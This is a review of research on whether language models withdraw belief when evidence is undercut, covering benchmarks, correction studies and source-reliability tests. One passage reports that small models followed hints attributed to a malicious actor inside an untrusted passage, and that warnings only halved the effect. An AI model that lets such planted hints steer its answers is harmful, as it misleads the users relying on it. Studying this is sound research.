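δ-NLI, from 2020, is the oldest of them and includes the image captions that Jhang used. Because undercutters and rebutters share its label "weakens", a model that treats every weakening sentence as a rebutter can get a perfect score. The task is also no longer very demanding. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, report 82.4% accuracy for a model with only 4 billion parameters.

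*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) provides a more structured dataset of about 95,000 questions on whether a general rule applies to an invented kind of thing. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a Wumox is a cat, which suggests that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives more information and must label it as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no impact.

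| Information about the Wumox | Added information | Dataset's label | Nearest message in the lead test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a cat | Cheetahs are cats, and cheetahs do not sleep in trees | Weakens | Partial undercutter |
| It is a cheetah, and cheetahs are cats | Cheetahs do not sleep in trees | Weakens | Rebutter |
| It is a cat | Dogs are not cats, and dogs do not sleep in trees | No impact | Irrelevant negative wording |
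| It is a cat | Cats sleep in beds | No impact | Neutral sentence |

The dataset gives the first two rows the same label, but a tester can tell them apart automatically because the Wumox has a different place in the hierarchy in each. The sentence about dogs is a ready-made control for negative wording.

The match is imperfect. An exception such as the cheetah makes the rule less trustworthy but not worthless, so there is no exact credence to return to. The exception might also count slightly against the conclusion, since the Wumox could be another exception. The questions ask for a label and give no rates, so a tester would have to add rates and ask for a probability.

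Only ArgGYM among these sources labels undercutting. Deveci and colleagues generate small formal theories made of premises, rules and preferences, and a program computes which claims stand. The theories include rebutting, undercutting and undermining, which attacks a premise.

In one of ArgGYM's twelve tasks, a model sees a failed claim and must identify each point where its support broke down, the cause, and the type of attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash got every detail right in 57.5% of these problems, but its average score with partial credit was 93.6 out of 100, so it usually identified most of the attacks.

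But a model can identify an attack correctly and still respond to it wrongly. In the conversations that Sadhu and colleagues generated, GPT-5-mini correctly said that a new fact weakened its current conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma-4-31B recognised 97% of weakening facts when it answered the question about the conclusion first, but only 26% when the question about the fact's effect came first. A tester who wants both a diagnosis and a credence should therefore ask for them in separate calls.

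Training on formal problems may not help with ordinary ones either. Deveci and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on ArgGYM and raised its rate of complete solutions from 20.4% to 53.3%. On Belief-R, the dataset with the student and the library, the model still scored about 50% and almost never revised a conclusion when it should have.

ArgGYM's verdicts also differ from credences in a way that could mislead a tester. The program labels a claim "overruled" when every argument for it has failed, whether its only support was undercut or a stronger argument rebutted it. To tell these cases apart, the tester also has to check the opposite claim, which a successful rebuttal can justify but an undercutter does not support.

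### Do people agree on the labels?

A formal program determines ArgGYM's labels, and Allaway and McKeown derive theirs from a theory of how general statements work and from earlier studies of human reasoning. People must check items written in ordinary language. Even simpler labels can be unreliable, as Jhang's and Xu's datasets showed.

Some of the trouble comes from papers using "rebuttal" differently. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) use a language model to pick out the arguments in a text and sort the attacks on them. Their example is "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." They class "The lawn isn't wet at all" as a rebuttal, but under ArgGYM's definitions it would be undermining, because it denies the premise.

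The difference changes the correct credence. In the lead test, the equivalent message is that the instrument did not read positive for sample 14. If the instrument gave a reading, and can only read positive or negative, it must have read negative, and credence should fall to 0.05. A tester who had classified this message as an undercutter would mark the correct answer of 0.05 as an overcorrection.

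It is therefore better to ask annotators what a message does than what type it is. One group could read the background and the message, but not the original evidence, and judge whether the message makes the claim less likely. Another group could read all three and judge whether the original evidence still has any bearing on the claim. Their answers sort the messages as follows.

| | Evidence still tells them something | Evidence tells them nothing |
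|---|---|---|
| **Message alone doesn't affect the claim** | Irrelevant message | Full undercutter |
| **Message alone makes the claim less likely** | Rebutter | Hybrid of the two |

These questions can catch mistakes that a quick reading would miss. Pirozelli and colleagues give "The sprinkler ran overnight" as an undercutter for the wet lawn. But people tend not to run sprinklers when they expect rain, so the message is also slight evidence that it didn't rain. Only some annotators may notice this, so the tester should either drop the item or specify that the sprinkler runs on a timer.

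Raw agreement can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If half the messages are undercutters and half are rebutters, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 80% agreement is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The tester could keep only the items on which, say, four out of five annotators in each group agree, and report how many items this removes.

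Annotators should also give probabilities, even for the lead test, where the correct answer follows from the stated rates. People often consider why they are being told something, and may take "the instrument printed its readings at random" as a hint that the water is clean. If their answers also settle well below 0.30, the wording may suggest something the tester didn't intend. A model that gave similar answers would still be wrong by the stated rates, but the tester would have good reason to rewrite the message before attributing the error to the model.

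## What do models do when evidence is discredited?

In most experiments, discredited evidence still influences models' answers too much, sometimes even after they have written that something is wrong with it. Some models discount it well on some tasks, and only a few results hint at a model overcorrecting past its baseline. None of these experiments uses the full set of matched messages from the lead test, so some are better evidence about undercutting than others.

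### Corrections that leave a trace

Ding's tests of corrected statements show a clear case of incomplete withdrawal. Ding used 200 corrections, such as one that moved a meeting from Thursday to Monday, ended each text with words such as "To confirm, the meeting is on", and compared the probabilities of the old and new values as continuations. In eight of the nine models, the log ratio of the old value's probability to the new value's was 0.6 to 2.3 nats higher than in the control, where Thursday was the day of a dinner.

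A model can show a pull of this size and still answer "Monday". Suppose a model in the control gives Thursday log-odds of −6 against Monday, a probability of about 0.25%. A pull of 1.65 nats, the figure for Llama-3.2-3B, would raise this to only 1.3%. The same pull would matter a great deal if the remaining evidence were weaker. It would raise credence from the lead test's baseline of 0.30 to 0.69.

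Ding also traced how the old value reached the answer. A language model computes an internal state for each token as it processes text, and later tokens draw on those states through a mechanism called attention. A correction can't change states the model has already computed. Ding blocked some of these attention connections and measured the pull again.

When Ding stopped the answer from attending to the correction, the pull increased in all nine models, so the correction had been reducing it. In six models, the pull survived when the answer could not attend to the old statement, and disappeared only when Ding cut off every later position from that statement. In those models, the old value had therefore been reaching the answer through the text in between, including the correction. In the other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, cutting the direct connection removed about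 half of the pull or more.

Marking the old statement as wrong in advance left at least 72% of its pull in every model. Ding tested this by replacing the model's original internal states for the statement with those it computes when the word "Mistake:" comes before it. Ding concludes that adding a correction to a text works less well than removing the mistaken part.

The corrections rebut the first statement as well as undercut it, so the models were given the right answer. This makes the first statement's remaining influence more surprising. But the test can't show what a model would answer if it were told only that the first statement was worthless.

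### Advice from a source no better than chance

A test by Guo and colleagues comes much closer to a full undercutter. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them what a separate predictor had answered. In one version, the predictor was right 25% of the time, picked each wrong option equally often, and had chosen D for the current question.

With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its prediction should have no effect, just like a reading from the instrument that printed at random.

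Guo and colleagues derive the correct response for any stated accuracy r. If D is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is right, the predictor makes a mistake with probability 1 − r and has three wrong options to choose from, so it names D with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the Bayes factor, and its logarithm is the correct shift in the log-odds of D:

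shift = log(3r/(1 − r))

The shift is zero when the stated accuracy is 25%, positive above that and negative below it. The researchers varied the stated accuracy and counted each model's answers over 200 runs on each of 200 questions.

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift, in nats | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
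| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

When a source with chance accuracy predicted an option, Gemma chose that option in 72% of runs, up from 49%, and Qwen chose it in 85%, also up from 49%. Treating the shift from a source with 95% accuracy as the effect of good evidence gives a rough return fraction. By this estimate, the information that the source was only guessing removed 17% of the effect in Gemma and 32% in Qwen.

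The result in the top row is stranger. Both models became more likely to choose the option named by a predictor that is never right, even though such a prediction rules that option out and is therefore a decisive rebutter. The models failed to infer what the bad track record implied about the prediction, although they could move away from an option when a message rejected it outright. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 nats in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

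Some of the models' written reasoning suggests that they treated the hint as an order. When the hint was attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", one Gemma response concluded that it had to choose the letter the malicious actor believed was correct. Even hints attributed to the malicious actor raised the log-odds of the suggested option by 0.44 nats on average in both models, though the same hint attributed to the user's dog raised them by more than 2 nats.

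Warning models not to trust a hint reduced its effect by only about half. The researchers placed the hint inside a passage from an imaginary question-and-answer site, and in some versions added that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer. The warning reduced the effect of a professor's hint on Qwen from 3.67 nats to 1.71, and that of a dog's hint from 2.01 to 0.99. The effect on Gemma fell by about 1.5 nats for both sources but stayed above 1.6.

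The results show that a model can still give some weight to a source when told in exact terms that the source is worthless, but they don't show how common this is in models larger than these two. They are also limited because the models learned about the source's accuracy before they saw its prediction, whereas an undercutter often arrives after the evidence has already influenced the model.

### Spotting a flaw and using the figure anyway

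Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested larger models on evidence that contained its own undercutter. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst in this example, disagreed with the others and described a sensible method. The analyst's statistics were valid in some versions and impossible in others.

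One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. For a figure near 75%, a sample of that size would normally give an interval about 3.5 points wide, so the stated method could not have produced this one.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

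The analyst's influence is 0 if the model adopts the other sources' figure and 1 if it adopts the analyst's. In one case, the analyst said 49% while the others were at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious and that "something seems off", then estimated 52% to 55%. The analyst's influence was therefore between 0.82 and 0.91.

The table shows how often each model identified the impossible interval when it reviewed the claim alone. It then gives the analyst's influence in the full thread, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a checklist of the exact statistical checks to make.

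| Model | Identified the flaw alone | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
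| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

With the ordinary prompt, the analyst had almost as much influence when citing impossible statistics as when citing valid ones. An impossible number should add nothing, so the fairest baseline is the same method described without statistics. Compared with that baseline, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

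The models seldom mentioned the problem in the thread. In the retention example, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

A different kind of failure occurred in a marketing example, where the p-value was smaller than the analyst's test could produce. No model identified this flaw more than 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim alone. A model that misses the flaw can't be expected to discount the p-value.

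The checklist helped models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, although only because the researchers already knew what was wrong. In the table, the gap between the two widened in all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4 and from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5. Pradhan and Goley nevertheless conclude that the checklist made models sceptical across the board, because some of them, including both larger Claude models, also trusted valid statistics less.

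In this design, unlike in the lead test, nobody tells the model that the evidence is bad, and there is no exact figure for the model to return to. An impossible interval undercuts itself, but it might also suggest that the analyst made up the whole study. A reader could then reasonably ignore even the description of the method.

### When one cause explains the evidence

Results have been better in studies of explaining away, in which learning of one cause of an event makes another cause less likely. If a lawn is wet, for instance, learning that a sprinkler ran on a timer weakens the evidence for rain, even though the sprinkler doesn't affect the weather.

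Suppose rain and the sprinkler each have a 50% chance, independently, and each wets the lawn 80% of the time, while nothing else does. Seeing the wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.69, and learning that the sprinkler ran lowers it to 0.55. It stays above 0.50 because the lawn is more likely to be wet after both rain and the sprinkler (96%) than after the sprinkler alone (80%). If each cause always wet the lawn, the probability would return to 0.50. Explaining away therefore usually undercuts the evidence only partly, and does so completely only when the second cause is certain to produce the effect.

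Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, and Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave models stories about two independent causes of one effect and compared their answers with those of 48 students from an earlier experiment. They measured explaining away, which is how much lower the probability of one cause is when the other is known to be present rather than absent, given that the effect occurred. For the students, the difference was only about 0.1. Dettki found explaining away in 27 of 30 models, and 24 of them showed more of it than the students.

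Most of the models also avoided a second mistake that the students made. When nobody knows whether the effect occurred, learning about one independent cause should not change the probability of the other, but the students changed their answers. In the terms of the lead test, the models that avoided this mistake had a sound defeater-only baseline.

The stories gave no probabilities, so more explaining away is not necessarily better. Under the assumptions in the lawn example, the correct difference is 0.45. If each cause works only half the time, and other things wet the lawn on 30% of days, it is about 0.12. The students' 0.1 is reasonable under cautious assumptions like these, and Dettki and colleagues found that people did seem to allow for causes the story hadn't mentioned. Most models kept more strictly to the stated causes.

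Adding irrelevant text to the story weakened explaining away in many models, and asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. Reasoning also helped models that had shown no explaining away when they answered immediately, such as Claude 3 Haiku, but slightly reduced it in some that had shown a lot of it, such as GPT-4o. These models are old, so the averages may not describe current ones.

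The same format could reveal overcorrection even without stated probabilities. If rain and the sprinkler act independently and neither interferes with the other, someone who has seen the wet lawn and then learns about the sprinkler should consider rain at least as likely as if they knew about the sprinkler but had not seen the lawn. A tester could ask for both probabilities and compare them.

### When a warning discredits a record

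In a test with real documents, models' judgements returned to roughly where they should be after a warning. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) had models judge answers that cited internet technical standards. Each model had to decide whether the cited standard was still in force or a newer one had replaced it. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements.

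The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. These counts show how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | From the documents alone | With the faulty record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Every judge did worse with the extra information. The researchers then either warned the judges that the record was incomplete or presented its line as an unverified note from an automated tool. The first three judges recovered most of their lost catches with either message, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13 lost catches.

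False alarms also came back after the warning, with the judges again objecting to some older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing. The judges had made the same mistakes when they had only the documents, so the return of these errors isn't evidence of overcorrection. The warning removed the record's influence and returned the judges to roughly their documents-only baseline, including its errors.

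The warning only partly undercut the evidence. The record still marked half of the replaced standards correctly, so the words "in force" were twice as likely to appear for a standard that was in force as for a replaced one. An ideal judge who knew how much was missing would therefore have kept a weight of 0.69 nats. The actual judges were told only that some replacements might be missing, so they could not calculate this weight.

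The wording of the record mattered less than a warning about it. When the researchers changed "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded", the judges still missed many of the outdated citations. They apparently took the lack of a recorded replacement as evidence that none existed, even though the documents they were given suggested otherwise.

### Recognising a problem and revising the answer

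Like GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-70B recognised weakening facts in Sadhu and colleagues' conversations without revising its conclusions. It labelled 85% of these facts correctly but gave the right new answer only 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 held on to its answers the most of the nine models. On problems about general rules with exceptions, it was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its current conclusion, but 3.5% of the time when the fact should have turned a "yes" into a "no".

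Letting a model reason first could remove the problem. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate after supporting facts than after opposing ones, but the difference was about one point when it used extended reasoning.

These facts usually made the opposite answer correct, so they worked more like rebutters than undercutters. The results of Sadhu and colleagues are still relevant, because a model that keeps a conclusion even when the correct answer has become "no" may well keep it when it has only lost its support. But they don't show whether a model that did abandon the conclusion would suspend judgement or adopt the opposite conclusion.

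Newer and larger models vary just as widely. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources contradicted each other. In one part of the test, one of the two sources had been right more often in the past. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate call, which of the two claims it would choose. They then swapped the sources' records and asked again.

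| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

Every model in the table could identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol switched its choice to that source every time, but Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not change overall. In another part of the test, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether several reports rested on independent evidence, while GPT-6 Sol's shifted by less than one point.

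Zhang and colleagues compared a worse source with a better one, but the worse source still gave some reason to believe its claims, so this isn't a case of undercutting either. A forced choice also doesn't show how far a model's confidence moved. The model could stop choosing a discredited source's claim because it no longer had any reason to believe the claim, or because it had started to believe the opposite.

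### How strong is the evidence for overcorrection?

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the only model in Ding's test that favoured Thursday less after the correction than in the control. The difference was −2.23 nats (95% interval −2.57 to −1.90), which divides the odds of Thursday by about nine. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, favoured Thursday 1.35 nats more after the correction than in the control, so the reversal seems to come from the later training that taught the model to follow instructions.

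It is less clear that this was a mistake. Unlike the control, the corrected version includes a statement that someone got the day of the meeting wrong, so a reader could reasonably rule out Thursday more firmly. The same shift would be an obvious overcorrection if the correction had been only that the first sentence was filler text.

Guo and colleagues' hints from a malicious actor produced some movement in the same direction. The average shift was +0.44 nats, but the standard deviation across questions was about 1.1. If the shifts were roughly normally distributed, the suggested option lost support on about a third of the questions, though some of those losses would be noise. One Gemma response reasoned, "The malicious actor suggested A, so I must reject A". This is a fair inference about someone who is trying to mislead and so has a motive to name a wrong answer. If the source were only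 guessing, the same inference would be a mistake, because it would treat a random answer as evidence against the option it named. The average shifts for the 25% predictor were well above zero, but they don't show how often a model made that mistake.

Other results look like overcorrection but have different causes. Jhang found that stated probabilities moved the wrong way more often after "Someone said that", but many of those movements were probably noise. A model that abandons a correct answer because a user criticises it also loses confidence too easily, but it has received no new information about its evidence. Pradhan and Goley's checklist lowered the influence of valid statistics on Sonnet 4.5 from 0.72 to 0.42, although nobody had discredited those statistics.

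In Shah and colleagues' test, the warning "this record is incomplete" brought the more capable models (Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude) only most of the way back to the level of objections they raised from the documents alone. A model that overcorrected, by treating the warning as evidence that the cited standard was out of date, would have raised more objections than it did from the documents alone. The result is indirect evidence against a large general tendency to overcorrect, though the test used one kind of document and measured verdicts rather than probabilities.

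### Do people do any better?

People often keep relying on information after they learn it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained features of the fire.

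A 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard is closer to the lead test. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance, then told them the scores were made up. People given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. The disclosure was an undercutter, since a made-up score is not evidence of either high or low ability, and the participants didn't withdraw their earlier judgements enough.

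Belief can also fall below its starting point. In a 2026 experiment, people believed false claims less than they had at the start after a debriefing that also rebutted those claims. This may not be overcorrection, because the debriefing gave people reasons against the claims as well as taking away reasons for them. Ding's corrections raise the same difficulty. Identifying overcorrection here would require a baseline from people who saw the debriefing without the original claims.

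People also hold on to abandoned readings of sentences, which led Ding to look for the same effect in models. In a 2006 study that Ding describes, people completed sentence fragments after reading either a misleading sentence or a version in which a comma prevented the misreading. They used the abandoned structure in 33.6% of completions after the misleading sentence and 29.1% after the version with the comma. Many models gave the opposite result, but the comparison is unreliable because this happened when the models began writing misleading sentences of their own, which Ding's scoring had to exclude.

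Neither people nor models reliably disregard discredited evidence. It is hard to say which do worse, because experiments on people mostly measure what they mention or how they rate themselves, while those on models measure log-odds or choices. In the explaining-away studies, however, both groups answered the same questions, and most models withdrew more support than the students did.

### Why do the results differ so much?

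Wording is one reason. Two of Guo and colleagues' messages should have had much the same effect on Qwen 3.5 2B. "The answer is not (X)" lowered the log-odds of X by 3.1 nats, but a prediction of X from a source that is never right, which leaves the model to infer that X is wrong, raised them by 2.0. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Giving the models a principle for weighing sources, rather than a structured record of the same facts, increased the effect of swapping the sources' histories by 39 and 47 percentage points.

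An undercutter such as "the instrument was printing random readings" also requires the model to infer that it should ignore the reading. Telling the model to "ignore the reading" would probably improve the results, but it would test whether the model follows instructions instead of whether it makes that inference. In Shao and colleagues' experiments with overlapping reports, models that obeyed an instruction to discount evidence often discounted it too much.

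Reasoning before answering helps on some tasks. It nearly eliminated Qwen3-32B's resistance to opposing facts, and it kept irrelevant text from disrupting explaining away. Both tasks have a small structure that a model can work through step by step. But the models Guo and colleagues tested also reasoned at length and then followed the dog, and those Pradhan and Goley tested sometimes identified an interval as impossible and then rejected that conclusion. A tester therefore can't assume that a flaw affected a model's answer just because the model's written reasoning mentions it.

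Model size explains only some of the differences between models. In Ding's test, the pull was 1.65 nats in a model with 3 billion parameters, 0.56 in one with 32 billion and 1.88 in one with 70 billion. Larger models from the same family made fewer mistakes overall in Sadhu and colleagues' conversations. But in Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B barely responded to a source's record, while Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-6 Sol responded strongly, although all four could identify the better source.

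Differences in training may account for some of this. The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-following version suggests as much, and so does a small experiment in which Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model from scratch. The model first learned that one source of hints was informative and another was not. When the researchers then rewarded it for following hints from either source, it began to follow the uninformative one, although it still gave more weight to the informative one. Training that rewards agreement could have produced the same habit in Qwen and Gemma, but the researchers had no access to the records that would show whether it did.

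The amount of competing material also matters. Pradhan and Goley trained a simple classifier, or probe, to detect invalid statistics from the internal states of two models, using one topic for training and another for testing. When the model read the suspicious claim alone, the probe scored about 0.87 at separating valid from impossible numbers, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source thread, the score fell to 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo. The information had become much harder to find, though it may still have been present in a form the probe couldn't detect.

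The lead test gives a model one reading and one message about it, so it is nearer the easy end of this range. A model could return to 0.30 in this test and still rely on the same faulty reading when it appears in a file with a dozen other reports.
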